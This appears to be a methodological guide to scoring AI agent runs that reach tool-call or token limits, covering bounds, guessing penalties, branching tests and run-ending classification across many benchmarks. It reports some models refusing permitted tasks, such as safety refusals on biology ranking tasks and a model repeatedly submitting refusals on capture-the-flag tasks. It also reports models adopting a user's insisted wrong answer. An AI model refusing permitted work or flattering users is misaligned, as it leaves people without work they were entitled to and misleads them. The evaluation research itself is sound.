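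A weaker assumption is that capped runs would succeed at most as often as completed ones. The upper end of each range then falls to *a*, the success rate among completed runs, giving 57.0–60.0% for A and 52.5–75.0% for B. The ranges still overlap, so this assumption doesn't show which has the higher success rate either.

Bounds are most useful when few outcomes are missing. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) compared three setups of a financial agent on 270 scheduled episodes each, with 7 to 10 unknown outcomes per setup. The resulting ranges, 44.8–48.5%, 30.0–32.6% and 25.9–28.5%, do not overlap, so the setups rank in the same order whatever the missing outcomes were.

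With many missing outcomes, even the direction of an effect can be uncertain. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured anchoring by comparing two conditions with 200 cases each. Claude Haiku 4.5 had three missing outcomes, so its effect lies between 20.0 and 21.5 points. Claude Fable 5 returned 40 empty responses in one condition and 34 in the other, so its effect could be anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5 points. The width of each range is the sum of the percentages of outcomes missing from the two conditions, which for Claude Fable 5 are 20% and 17%, giving 37 points.

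The evaluator also has to decide what counts as missing. *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a study of image recognition, computes its bounds over a fixed 500 images per task. A technical failure that leaves no response counts as wrong for one bound and right for the other, while an invalid response counts as wrong for both. By the same logic, an unreadable forced answer is an observed failure rather than a missing outcome.

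Missing answers have a larger effect when tasks are scored in all-or-nothing groups. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a study of reasoning about preferences, 185 of 8,640 responses (2.1%) stopped at the token limit. One of the study's measures requires a model to get all six tasks in a group right. The cut-off responses affected 144 groups, which is 10% of them if each task belongs to only one group. The upper bound on this measure counts missing answers as right, but a group still fails if any of its observed answers is wrong.

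### Why completed-only scores usually flatter

Agents use more calls on hard questions and get them wrong more often, so leaving out capped runs usually makes the test easier. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) gave agents ten search calls to answer questions about Korean topics. For most models, runs with wrong answers used more calls than runs with right ones and often came close to the limit. One model, A.X-4.0, used fewer calls in its wrong runs, probably because it stopped early.

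A completed-only score also rewards agents for not answering, because it excludes any question on which the agent keeps searching until the limit. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, had 1,053 incomplete runs. In 744 of them the agent declared itself finished with required work still open, and in 219 it reached the limit of 150 actions. A completed-only score would count the 744 as failures but exclude the 219. It would count all 87 incomplete runs by Gemini 3.7 Flash, since none of them reached the limit, while Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs.

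*AhaBench* (2026), which tests whether agents learn from experience, reports accuracy both ways. The table shows results for its full-teaching condition, with 50 requests per model. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Answered | Right | Accuracy on answered requests | Accuracy on all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 18 | 18 | 100.0% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 | 39 | 97.5% | 78.0% |
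| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 49 | 47 | 95.9% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 49 | 45 | 91.8% | 90.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 35 | 32 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 38 | 32 | 84.2% | 64.0% |
| Hy3 Preview | 28 | 22 | 78.6% | 44.0% |

Kimi K2 Thinking answered 18 of 50 requests, all correctly, and falls from first place to last when unanswered requests are counted as wrong. Some of the unanswered requests may not have been capped runs, but the calculation is the same. Kimi's perfect record on 18 requests is weak evidence about the other 32, and without an assumption about those, its accuracy on all 50 could be anywhere from 36% to 100%.

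Search agents can also leave a large share of runs unanswered. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), 38.0% of runs by one agent, Tongyi-DR, ended without a final answer, mostly because the conversation overflowed the context window.

Leaving out unanswered runs makes sense when a study is about the answers themselves. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) examines whether agents reach right answers through faulty searches. Its main results cover only runs with a substantive answer, leaving out refusals, crashes and runs that reached the tool-call limit without an answer. It reports results for all runs alongside. But the models didn't all answer the same questions, so differences between them in the main results may partly reflect which questions each one answered.

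### Runs that something else cut short

An agent in a capped run had its full allowance of tool calls, unlike an agent whose run ended because a server failed. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of program optimization, scores timeouts and excessive memory use as the agent's failures. It has 768 scored runs for eight agents. Another 345 attempts ended in provider errors, cancellations and similar faults, and the evaluators continued or replaced these without scoring them.

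Replacing runs makes it possible to keep the better attempt, even unintentionally. *Accelerate Bench* avoids this by selecting runs only by completion time and status. *Async-RBench* (2026) likewise reruns attempts that infrastructure faults made impossible to score, and never picks the best of several valid ones. It applies its normal scoring to runs that exhaust their budget, so its rule that missing scores never become zeros does not exclude them, as completed-only scoring would.

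Some benchmarks score a failed run as zero whether the agent or the harness caused the failure. *PAST-Bench* doesn't rerun crashed episodes, so they keep their score of zero. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests how well agents control their own running time, gives zero to 56 runs that left nothing to grade, including some whose work was lost when the run ended, possibly because of a harness fault.

### Guessing

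If a model reaches the limit in 30% of its runs on a test with four options and guesses at random in all of them, guessing adds an average of 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points, to its score. A model that reaches the limit in 5% of its runs gains only 1.25 points, so guessing alone can change the gap between the two models by 6.25 points.

In the 200-question example, B needed right answers from just over 18% of the capped runs to overtake A. Random guessing on a four-option test would get 25% right, so B could move ahead even if neither model had learned anything useful before reaching the limit.

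The evaluator can estimate how much of f is luck. Suppose the model knows the answer in a share s of its forced answers and guesses evenly among m options in the rest. Then

s = (f − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

If forced answers on a four-option test are right 40% of the time, s is 20%. The correction is rough because a model that can rule out two options does better than chance without knowing the answer.

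### Penalties for wrong answers

Another way to deal with guessing is to deduct k points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and zero for none. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of p − k(1 − p). This is positive only if

p > k / (1 + k)

With four options and a penalty of one third of a point for each wrong answer, a random guess scores zero on average. If the penalty is a full point, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 50%.

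*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) sets the confidence threshold first and derives the penalty for a wrong answer from it. To make answering worthwhile only above confidence t, the penalty must be t/(1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use mainly right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know".

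Applied to the 200 questions, a penalty changes the value of the fallback. It affects every wrong answer, including voluntary ones, while unreadable answers still score zero:

| Penalty per wrong answer | A, no fallback | A, with fallback | B, no fallback | B, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.0% | 58.5% | 52.5% | 60.5% |
| 1/3 | 44.3% | 44.8% | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 17.5% | 35.0% | 24.0% |

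At a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, forcing answers lowers B's score by 11 points, because only 30% of its forced answers are right. Without forced answers, B overtakes A at a penalty of about 0.22, because A voluntarily gave 76 wrong answers and B gave 35.

A penalty is fair only if the model is told about it in advance. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty in the prompt, as some human examinations do. But a model may not act on them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that many training methods teach one fixed attitude to risk, and that an earlier attempt to make models adapt to a stated target reportedly failed. It proposes a new method for training models to adapt. Evaluators can check whether a model does so by running it on the same questions at several thresholds. As the threshold rises, the model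 should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of them right.

Deducting points for wrong forced answers works only if the final message allows the model to decline. Otherwise, a model that answers incorrectly loses points for following the instruction to answer.

### The Science Prediction Universe

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the scoring rule can matter. In its evaluation, agents have up to eight hours to rank experiments by a measured outcome, such as the yield of a reaction. The score is the rank correlation between the submitted order and the true one. A perfect ranking scores 1, random rankings average 0, and an exactly reversed ranking scores −1. By default, a run without a valid ranking file also scores −1.

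Thirteen configurations (combinations of a model, a harness and a reasoning effort) each attempted 100 public tasks once. The table gives eight of them:

| Configuration | Rejected files | Refusals | No file | Missing as −1 | After file recovery | Scored runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.431 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.421 | 0.422 |
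| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.388 |
| Doubao | 33 | 0 | 0 | −0.126 | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.259 | 0.259 | 0.308 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0.174 | 0.223 | 0.287 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 56 | 0 | −0.329 | −0.329 | 0.491 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 69 | 1 | −0.537 | −0.537 | 0.453 |

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rank twelfth and last, respectively, under the default rule, but first and second when only scored runs count. Nearly all their missing runs are safety refusals. Exhausted budgets hardly affected these scores, because the nine runs that reached the eight-hour limit had all already written a file, which the grader scored.

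The rejected files contained complete rankings in the wrong format. A fixed script recovered all 94 without changing the order of any ranking, which raised Doubao's mean by 0.44. Recovered files scored about as well as valid files from the same configurations, so there is no sign that the recovered work was unusually poor.

Scoring a missing file as −1 is harsher than scoring it as 0, which is what a random ranking would score on average. An agent that is about to run out of time should therefore submit any ranking, even a random one. If missing runs scored 0, Opus 5.5 would have a mean of about 0.22 and would still be in twelfth place, but only just behind the configuration above it.

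The study also used the other configurations' scores to test whether the missing tasks were harder. The eleven configurations other than Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 scored only 0.023 lower on the tasks missing for Opus 5.5 than on the tasks it completed, a difference that could easily be chance. This makes sense because the safety filter reacts to biological subject matter, not difficulty. Kimi-K3.1-Pro failed to produce a usable file for five tasks, and these were probably easier than the rest, since its competitors averaged 0.178 more on them. Its score on only the tasks it completed therefore probably understates its ability slightly.

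Tu and colleagues also calculated a task-adjusted mean to correct for such differences. They modeled each score as the sum of a task effect and a configuration effect, so that a configuration gets no advantage from having completed easier tasks. The adjustment moved Fable 5.1 from second place to fourth and changed no mean by more than 0.032. They also compared all thirteen configurations on the 28 public and private tasks that every configuration completed, but 20 of these tasks come from materials science.

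Both methods would be less reliable for capped runs. They estimate a task's difficulty from other agents' results, but an agent may reach its limit on a task that is hard only for that agent.

### Auto-MD-bench

The difference between scoring rules can also depend on how the evaluator averages. In *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), four agents built prediction models for 15 medical tasks, with three runs per task and 12 hours per run. Its penalized scores count invalid runs as zero, and its non-penalized scores leave them out.

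| Agent | Valid runs out of 45 | Penalized score | Non-penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | 45 | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| Codex | 45 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| AIDE | 45 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 33 | 0.355 | 0.467 |

AI Scientist v2 stays last under both rules, but its gap to AIDE shrinks from 0.119 to 0.007. All 12 of its invalid runs had malformed files, with errors such as wrong columns or patient identifiers. None timed out, so a format check before submission might have saved some of them.

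AIDE still ranks ahead of AI Scientist v2 only because Zhou and colleagues average the valid runs within each task and then weight every task equally. Based on the published task scores, averaging all 33 of AI Scientist v2's valid runs directly would give it about 0.484 and put it ahead of AIDE. Five of its invalid runs were on the three sepsis tasks, where it scores only 0.12 to 0.23 even with a valid file, so leaving those runs out of a direct average gives its better tasks more weight.

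Equal weighting removes this advantage as long as each task has at least one valid run. It can't correct for differences between runs of the same task, and on three tasks only one of the three runs is valid, so that run alone determines the task's score.

### Judges that run out of tokens

A language model that grades answers can also reach its limit before giving a verdict, so the scoring rule has to handle missing grades. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) studies this in mathematics. Pass@64 is the share of problems for which at least one of 64 attempts has the right answer. CoT-Pass@64 also requires a judge model to approve the reasoning in at least one of those correct attempts. The judge assesses each correct attempt three times, and approvals have to outnumber rejections.

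A judgment that runs out of tokens can't count as an approval, so a solution can fail even if no judge rejected it. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, the judge Gemma4 ran out on 33 to 54% of its judgments of Qwen3.5 models' solutions to competition problems, but on only 2 to 14% of its judgments of Gemma-4 models' solutions.

Across both model families in thinking mode, using Gemma4 as the judge lowered the score by 5.7 points relative to Pass@64, while using Qwen3.6 on the same solutions lowered it by 1.4 points. When Taşaltı and colleagues counted the judgments that Gemma4's budget had stopped as approvals, 92.7% of the 5.7-point drop disappeared. This is an upper bound on the budget's effect, because Gemma4 would have rejected some of those solutions if it had finished judging them.

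The same choice arises when the evaluator combines several judgments and some have no verdict. A majority rule leaves those judgments out, much like a completed-only score. A rule that requires all three judgments to approve counts a missing verdict as a rejection, like missing-as-zero. One small judge gave no verdict in 16.5% of its judgments, mostly because it failed to state one in the required form. It accepted 90% of unaltered correct solutions under the majority rule but only 36% when all three judgments had to approve. Some of that drop comes from real disagreement, as the judge often gave different verdicts on the same solution.

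## Testing whether the fallback changes a finding

The scoring rule can decide which model leads, so an evaluator who reports a lead should check whether it holds under a different fallback. Sometimes rescoring the stored runs is enough. Otherwise, the evaluator has to return to the point where each run reached its limit and try the other fallbacks from there.

### Rescoring the stored runs

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a conversation with something shorter when the context window fills. They found a coding session in which the agent had chosen a solution, lost it after the first compaction and built a workaround instead. They saved the session just before that compaction and continued it 35 times with each of three methods: their own (TC), an extension called pi-vcc, and the harness's default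 summary. A run succeeded if the agent's committed code implemented the original solution.

Nine of the 105 runs reached a 90-minute cap. Woolford and Suzuki scored these on the code committed by then, which happened to favor TC. Two of TC's three capped runs had already committed the planned solution, while the six capped runs under the other methods had committed nothing. Judging from the agent's reasoning, five further capped runs (one with TC and two with each alternative) were on course for the planned solution when time ran out. Woolford and Suzuki therefore repeated their tests under two other rules:

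| Rule for the capped runs | TC | pi-vcc | Default | p-value, TC against pi-vcc | p-value, TC against default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the committed code | 24 | 12 | 13 | 0.0028 | 0.0052 |
| Count TC's two capped successes as failures | 22 | 12 | 13 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| Also count the five runs on course as successes | 25 | 14 | 15 | 0.0045 | 0.0087 |

The third rule still counts TC's two capped successes. The conclusion stays the same because TC led by 11 or 12 runs and neither alternative changes the outcome of more than two runs in any group.

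These rules don't cover the worst case, in which all of TC's capped runs would have failed and all four of pi-vcc's would have succeeded. The counts would then be 22 and 16, and the p-value would rise to roughly 0.1. But two of those four pi-vcc runs showed no sign of working toward the planned solution, so the conclusion seems fairly safe.

### Branching from the limit

Rescoring can't reveal what an agent would have answered if asked, or what it would have found with more tool calls. A branching test can:

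1. Run the agent without telling it about the limit or the fallback.
2. When a run reaches the limit, let the last tool call finish and save the run's state.
3. Restore that state in separate sandboxes and give each copy a different ending: a hard stop, a forced answer, or a continuation with, for example, twice the budget.
4. Grade all three endings with the same grader.

Voluntary submissions are the same in every branch, so only the capped runs need to be branched. The hard stop needs no further model calls and the forced answer usually needs one, so the continuations use most of the extra compute.

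| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Forced answer minus hard stop | The credit that the fallback adds |
| Continuation minus hard stop | The success that the limit cut off |
| Continuation minus forced answer | What more work adds to an immediate answer |

If a continuation reaches its own limit, it should also end with a forced answer. Otherwise the last comparison mixes the effect of more work with the effect of the agent's failure to stop.

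Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison in their study of broken search tools. They found the first point in each run where the agent had judged five results in a row useless, replayed the conversation up to there and told the agent to answer. They then compared its success with that of the original run, which almost always went on searching:

| Model | Points compared | Right when told to answer | Right in the original run |
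|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 461 | 17.1% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 610 | 15.9% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 544 | 14.9% | 1.3% |

The original runs used about 2.5 more tool calls and did worse. The tool never recovered after five failures, so further searching was of little use, and most of these runs never produced an answer.

The result of the forced branch also depends on how its instructions are worded. Zhang and colleagues' instructions included the template "finish[answer]", and the agents often copied the word "answer" instead of filling it in. The researchers repaired these answers by asking the models again. Excluding two of the repaired conditions, they counted 3,834 such answers from the locally run models. The models then gave real answers in 3,254 of these cases, and 545 of those were correct. The repair changed whether three of the main comparisons were statistically significant.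 In one of them, the advantage of a forced stopping rule over a stated budget for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 6.6 points to 2.2.

### What the saved state has to contain

A branch is a fair continuation only if the conversation and the files come from the same moment. *SPROUT* (2026), which trains software agents by branching from earlier points in their runs, saves the files after all of a turn's tool calls have finished and pairs them with the conversation up to the last result. Each branch writes to its own layer, so it can't change another branch's files. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) also saves the state of the tools and the random seed.

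Running processes and open tool sessions are harder to save, and *RippleCP* (2026), a study of checkpoints for coding agents, doesn't capture them. An agent that has started a server or loaded data into a Python session would lose that work in the continuation, so the extra budget would look less useful than it is. Checkpoints otherwise take little time and storage. Restoring one took 9.7 seconds on average, and the compressed files averaged 14 MB. *RippleCP* also randomizes the order of the branches, which helps when a provider's speed changes during the day.

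### Why an earlier warning spoils the test

If the agent knows what will happen at the limit, the fallback has already affected the run before the branches separate. An agent that expects to be asked for a final answer can keep searching until the limit, whereas one that expects a hard stop may submit early. Cutting off the first agent at the limit therefore doesn't show how an agent that expected a hard stop would have done.

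The effect can be large. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B had a search tool that always failed, and it answered 4 of 300 questions unprompted. It answered 215 when the prompt stated the budget, allowed answers from memory and warned that a missing answer would count as wrong. Branching from the runs that were still unanswered would give no information about the roughly 210 questions that the model answered because of the warning.

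Branching works better with agents that get no warning. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit from 30 to 100 tool calls without displaying the budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average number of searches rose only from 13.8 to 14.2, so its behavior before the limit evidently depended little on where the limit was.

If the real evaluation includes a warning, the evaluator needs separate complete runs for each combination of warning and fallback. The runs without a warning should contain a neutral sentence instead, as in Nabi and colleagues' experiment.

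### Testing the difference between gains

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a forced answer can only raise the score above missing-as-zero, because the capped run would otherwise score zero. One lucky guess is enough to produce a gain. Testing whether the gain is above zero is therefore pointless, but testing whether it differs between two models or conditions is useful:

D = (F_B − H_B) − (F_A − H_A)

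F is a model's score with forced answers, and H is its score with a hard stop. In the 200-question example from the section on scoring, forced answers added 8.0 points for model B and 1.5 for model A, so D is 6.5 points.

To get a confidence interval, the evaluator draws 200 questions at random with replacement from the original 200, keeps both models' results for each question drawn, and recalculates D. The evaluator repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the values of D form the interval. If the models' correct forced answers were all on different questions, the interval would run from about 2 to 11 points.

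So the fallback clearly helps B more, but the example doesn't show which model is better. A leads by 4.5 points without the fallback, and B leads by 2 points with it. If the models' successes are unrelated, each lead is uncertain by about 10 points, so a ranking can reverse without either order being well established.

The evaluator has to keep repeated runs of a question together when resampling. If all five runs of each question always came out alike, 40 questions would give only 40 independent results. Treating the 200 runs as independent would make the interval less than half as wide as it should be. Nabi and colleagues resampled whole tasks for this reason. In their experiment, stating the budget added 4.4 points when the harness enforced it and 2.9 points when it didn't, so the gain was only 1.5 points larger with enforcement.

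*ThinkBit* (2026), a study of compressed language models, shows how a fallback can remove a lead. It compared compressed versions of Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, first with up to 32,000 tokens and no forced answer, and then with forced answers after smaller amounts of reasoning:

| Version | 32,000 tokens, not forced | Forced after 16,000 | Forced after 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rec-h2 (0.52 GB) | 39.0% | 41.0% | 43.4% |
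| Q2_K (0.78 GB) | 27.8% | 41.4% | 43.2% |

Forcing an answer adds 13.6 points for Q2_K but only 2.0 for Rec-h2, which eliminates Rec-h2's 11.2-point lead. *ThinkBit* concludes that the lead came from finishing more often, not from solving more problems. Finishing more often is still an advantage for a user whose software doesn't force answers.

### When forcing an answer early can do harm

A harness that forces an answer before the limit, to leave room for it, may displace a right answer that the model was about to give, so the evaluator should count losses as well as gains. *Answer Delivery Under a Shared Token Budget* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counted both for two reasoning models without tools, on 100 school mathematics problems with 2,048 tokens each. If there was no answer by token 1,984, the harness closed the reasoning and started the answer for the model.

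This raised the number of right answers from 82 to 90 for the Qwen model and from 80 to 87 for the DeepSeek model. All the gains came from problems that previously had no readable answer, and neither model lost a right answer. With 100 problems, however, zero losses are compatible with a true loss rate of up to 3.6%. Of the 26 new answers, 15 were right and 11 were wrong, so counting every new answer as a recovered solution would nearly double the apparent benefit.

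Chang and colleagues also checked whether the answers were already in the text. In runs that had continued without a forced answer, they took the last number as the answer if none was marked. This found only one more right answer per model, so most of the gain required the model to write something new, though a better parser might have found more.

### Adding a closed-book control

A correct forced answer may come from the evidence the agent gathered or from what the model already knew. To separate the two, the evaluator can add a closed-book control, in which the same model gets the question and the same final message but no tools or search results. The comparison should cover only the questions on which the agent reached the limit, since these are probably harder than the rest.

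In the 200-question example, model B gave 16 right forced answers in 60 capped runs. Suppose it gets nine of those 60 questions right in the closed-book control, including six of the 16. With the search, it then got ten questions right that it couldn't answer from memory and missed three that it could, for a net gain of seven. Whether a single closed-book answer is right depends partly on chance, so it is better to repeat the control several times.

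Prior knowledge can account for a surprising share of right answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 40% right when Zhang and colleagues' harness cut off its broken search tool, and those answers can hardly have been based on evidence.

Each model also needs its own control. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) ran several models on BrowseComp without tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% and gained 49.4 points with search. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without tools but gained only 28.5 points with search. If both models reached a limit early, MiniMax M2.5 could score higher because it can answer more questions from memory.

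### Search agents that already have the answer

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) used closed-book answers differently. It took BrowseComp-Plus questions that a model had answered wrongly without searching, inserted the wrong answer into the conversation as an earlier statement, and measured whether the model corrected it.

The search agents could search a fixed set of documents and open pages for up to 20 tool rounds. The harness then sent a final request without tools. In one experiment, two open models, Nemotron and Qwen3.5, answered 26 and 25 questions respectively, and each question was run with and without the earlier wrong answer. The four conditions were ordinary search, search with the right page at the top of the first results, an uninformative passage supplied at the start, and a decisive passage supplied at the start.

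When given the decisive passage, the agent had what it needed before its first search. Nemotron still searched until it reached the tool-call limit in 19 of 51 completed runs, then returned no text even when asked for a final answer.

| | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs with the decisive passage** | | |
| Started | 52 | 50 |
| Readable answers | 26 | 46 |
| Right answers | 21 | 44 |
| **All four conditions** | | |
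| Completed runs | 203 | 199 |
| No readable answer | 118 | 50 |
| Of these, used all 20 rounds | 106 | 43 |
| Of these, returned no text | 92 | 0 |

When Qwen3.5 had the decisive passage, it usually stopped before the round limit, after about eight searches. Only one of its failures at the limit occurred in that condition. Across all conditions, 31 of its unreadable replies ended in repeating text. Formatting mattered less. The scorer rejected answer lines in bold type in 23 Nemotron runs and four Qwen3.5 runs. Accepting those lines would raise Nemotron's right answers with the decisive passage from 21 to 25.

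Compared with the uninformative passage, the decisive one raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Much of this gap seems to come from Nemotron failing to deliver an answer. In a test without search tools, it answered correctly in 89% of responses to the same questions and passages, about the same share as Qwen3.5, which suggests that it can use the evidence. If the 19 runs that gave no answer had been right as often as Nemotron's readable answers (81%), it would have had about 15 more right answers.

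Pagadala and colleagues don't establish why the final request failed. An evaluator who sees this many empty replies should retry the request or require a submit tool before drawing conclusions about the model's ability.

### When the score is a rate of behavior

The risk is greater when an evaluation measures how often a model does something, such as adopting a false claim. Missing answers then usually make the model look better than it is, as in the test with altered tool results. Forcing an answer includes these runs in the count, but it also pushes the model to commit to an answer, which may cause the behavior being measured.

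In Pagadala and colleagues' ordinary search condition, Nemotron was recorded repeating its earlier error in none of 25 runs, compared with 21 of 100 in a separate set of runs with another configuration. But 17 of the 25 runs (68%) had no readable answer, so the true rate in the first set could be anywhere from 0 to 68%. The two sets also differed in their questions, reasoning settings, output limits and scorers, so missing answers may not explain the whole difference.

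Which responses are in the denominator can even reverse the direction of an effect. In an experiment without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages and an earlier wrong answer. In one version, the assistant offered the wrong answer as a guess. In another, the user insisted on it and asked for confirmation. The table shows how often two of the models gave the wrong answer when the passages were uninformative:

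| | Assistant's guess | User insists |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, all responses | 41.3% | 22.0% |
| gpt-oss, responses that commit to an answer | 52.7% | 67.9% |
| Gemma, all responses | 30.9% | 23.9% |
| Gemma, responses that commit to an answer | 64.5% | 78.7% |

When the user insists, the models appear to agree less often across all responses but more often among committed answers. The rates move in opposite directions because the models declined to answer more often when the user insisted. Both rates are correct, but the second compares different sets of questions, because the wording affects which questions the models answer.

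These models declined to answer, but the same thing can happen when runs use up their tool calls. If a false claim makes an agent search longer, more of its runs reach the limit, so the fallback affects the condition with the claim more than the one without it.

The no-search experiment also had a fallback, which prompted the model once more for a final answer if a response reached its output limit of 16,384 tokens or had no readable answer line. When the models had complete evidence and a confident wrong statement from the assistant, they adopted the wrong answer in 9.1% of responses. Leaving out responses completed in the extra turn didn't change that rate, so the fallback doesn't explain the result. The check is less informative about the other conditions. Without any evidence, 11% of Qwen3.5's responses failed even after the extra turn, mostly because of the output limit.

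A model that has declined to answer may also be especially likely to adopt the false claim when pushed to commit. Gemma declined to answer 383 times when given uninformative passages and no earlier answer. After a confident wrong statement, it stopped declining in 193 of these cases and adopted the wrong answer in 160 of them. A final message that rules out "I don't know" could have a similar effect, although it requires an answer rather than supplying one. An evaluator can test this by sending two versions of the final message from the same saved state, one that lets the model say it cannot determine the answer and one that doesn't.

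## Reporting capped runs and comparing published scores

Readers can judge how much a fallback matters only if the evaluator publishes how many runs ended without an answer, and why. Reaching the tool-call limit is one of several causes, and sometimes a minor one.

### Classifying how runs ended

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, tested 15 open-weight models on 24 everyday, office and technical tasks, each under two or more conditions. Each run could use up to 48 model requests, 64 tool calls and 98,304 output tokens. A fixed rule gave every one of the 1,080 runs exactly one ending:

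| How the run ended | Evidence in the log | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary submission | The agent called the finishing tool | 823 |
| Text without a tool call | The last reply contains only ordinary text | 98 |
| Unread tool call | The last reply contains a tool call, or part of one, that the server could not read | 78 |
| Stuck | A detector found repeated identical actions or errors | 35 |
| Exhausted budget | The run reached its limit on output tokens (23) or model requests (11) | 34 |
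| Truncated reply | The last reply hit its own output limit before any action | 12 |
| Server or harness failure | An error outside the agent ended the run | 0 |

In the original data, 165 runs ended in a text-only reply. In 63 of them, the text was a tool call in an XML-like format that the server didn't recognize, and in four it was a bare set of tool arguments. The table counts these 67 as unread tool calls, along with 11 runs in which the server reported a parsing error.

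Of the 257 runs without a submission, only 34 (13%) had exhausted a budget for the whole run, and none had reached the limit of 64 tool calls. Raising the limits would have made little difference to most of the others. The share of these runs that exhausted a budget also differs between models. Qwen3.5 9B failed to submit in 13 runs, and 11 of those had exhausted a budget. Nemotron-3-nano 4B failed to submit in 69 of its 72 runs, and none of those had exhausted a budget.

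On other benchmarks, most failed runs end at a limit. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), which tests agents under fixed budgets, 79% of the 3,725 failed runs ended at a limit on output, calls or the total budget. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were timeouts, though the share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the harness. An evaluator therefore has to count how many runs ended in each way for each model and harness.

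A single label for both how a run ended and how it was graded can mislead, so it helps to record the two separately. *When Agents Fail* (2026) counts a correct result as a success even if the harness later exits abnormally, but doesn't count the run as clean. *ToolBottleneckBench* labeled 849 failures as tool-selection errors because its grader checked tool selection first, but the agents in those runs had made no tool calls, and 838 of the runs had hit the output cap.

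How a run ended doesn't always show why it failed, either. The UK AI Security Institute analyzed 6,390 transcripts of nine models on capture-the-flag tasks. An attempt ended only when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens, so every failed attempt looked like a capped run. But one model didn't engage with the task in about 30% of its attempts. It kept sending refusals through the submit tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve those tasks.

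Three measures can expose such problems before anyone reads a full transcript: the number of messages per run, the share of each message type, and the share of the model's messages that contain a tool call. The refusing model's attempts formed a cluster at about 800 messages. Three other models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and their transcripts often contained requests for more information or statements that the task was impossible.

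### Tool calls that the harness does not read

When the server doesn't recognize a tool call in the model's output, it returns a normal response with an empty list of tool calls. The harness then has nothing to execute, and the model appears to have decided not to act. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) call an action "masked" if it appears in the model's raw output but not in the structured record.

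For a server to recognize a model's tool calls, its template and its tool-call parser must use the same format. The template turns the conversation and the list of tools into the text that the model reads, including instructions on how to write a call. The parser then looks for that format in the reply. Wang and Sang tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 200 cases from BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls. With the setup documented for the model's family, the server recognized no calls. Replacing only the template or only the parser recovered none, but replacing both recovered 196. On one set of simple calls, the official score rose from 0.00 to 0.96 with the same model weights.

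A mismatch can also distort comparisons between models of different sizes. With the mismatched setup, the server reported zero calls for all five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on a set of 100 programming problems. But the number of outputs that appeared to contain a call rose from 0 for the smallest model to 80 for the largest, so the server missed more of the larger models' calls.

Fixing the interface doesn't guarantee a better score. On 115 customer service tasks, the repair raised executed calls from 0 to 636 but solved tasks only from 7 to 10, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the model solved seven tasks before the repair without using any tools, a score above zero doesn't prove that the tools were working.

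Before attributing missing calls to a model, an evaluator can make three checks:

1. Read the raw output of some runs that ended without a tool call.
2. Require the model to call a tool on the same server. If the server can't read this call either, the setup is at fault. Success is weaker evidence, because a required call may take a different path through the server.
3. Search the stored outputs with a second parser. Wang and Sang found 97 well-formed calls in 100 outputs this way, and 92 passed the official check.

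The third check can recover the score only for a test with a single call per case. In a longer run, the harness never executed the call, so there are no later turns to score.

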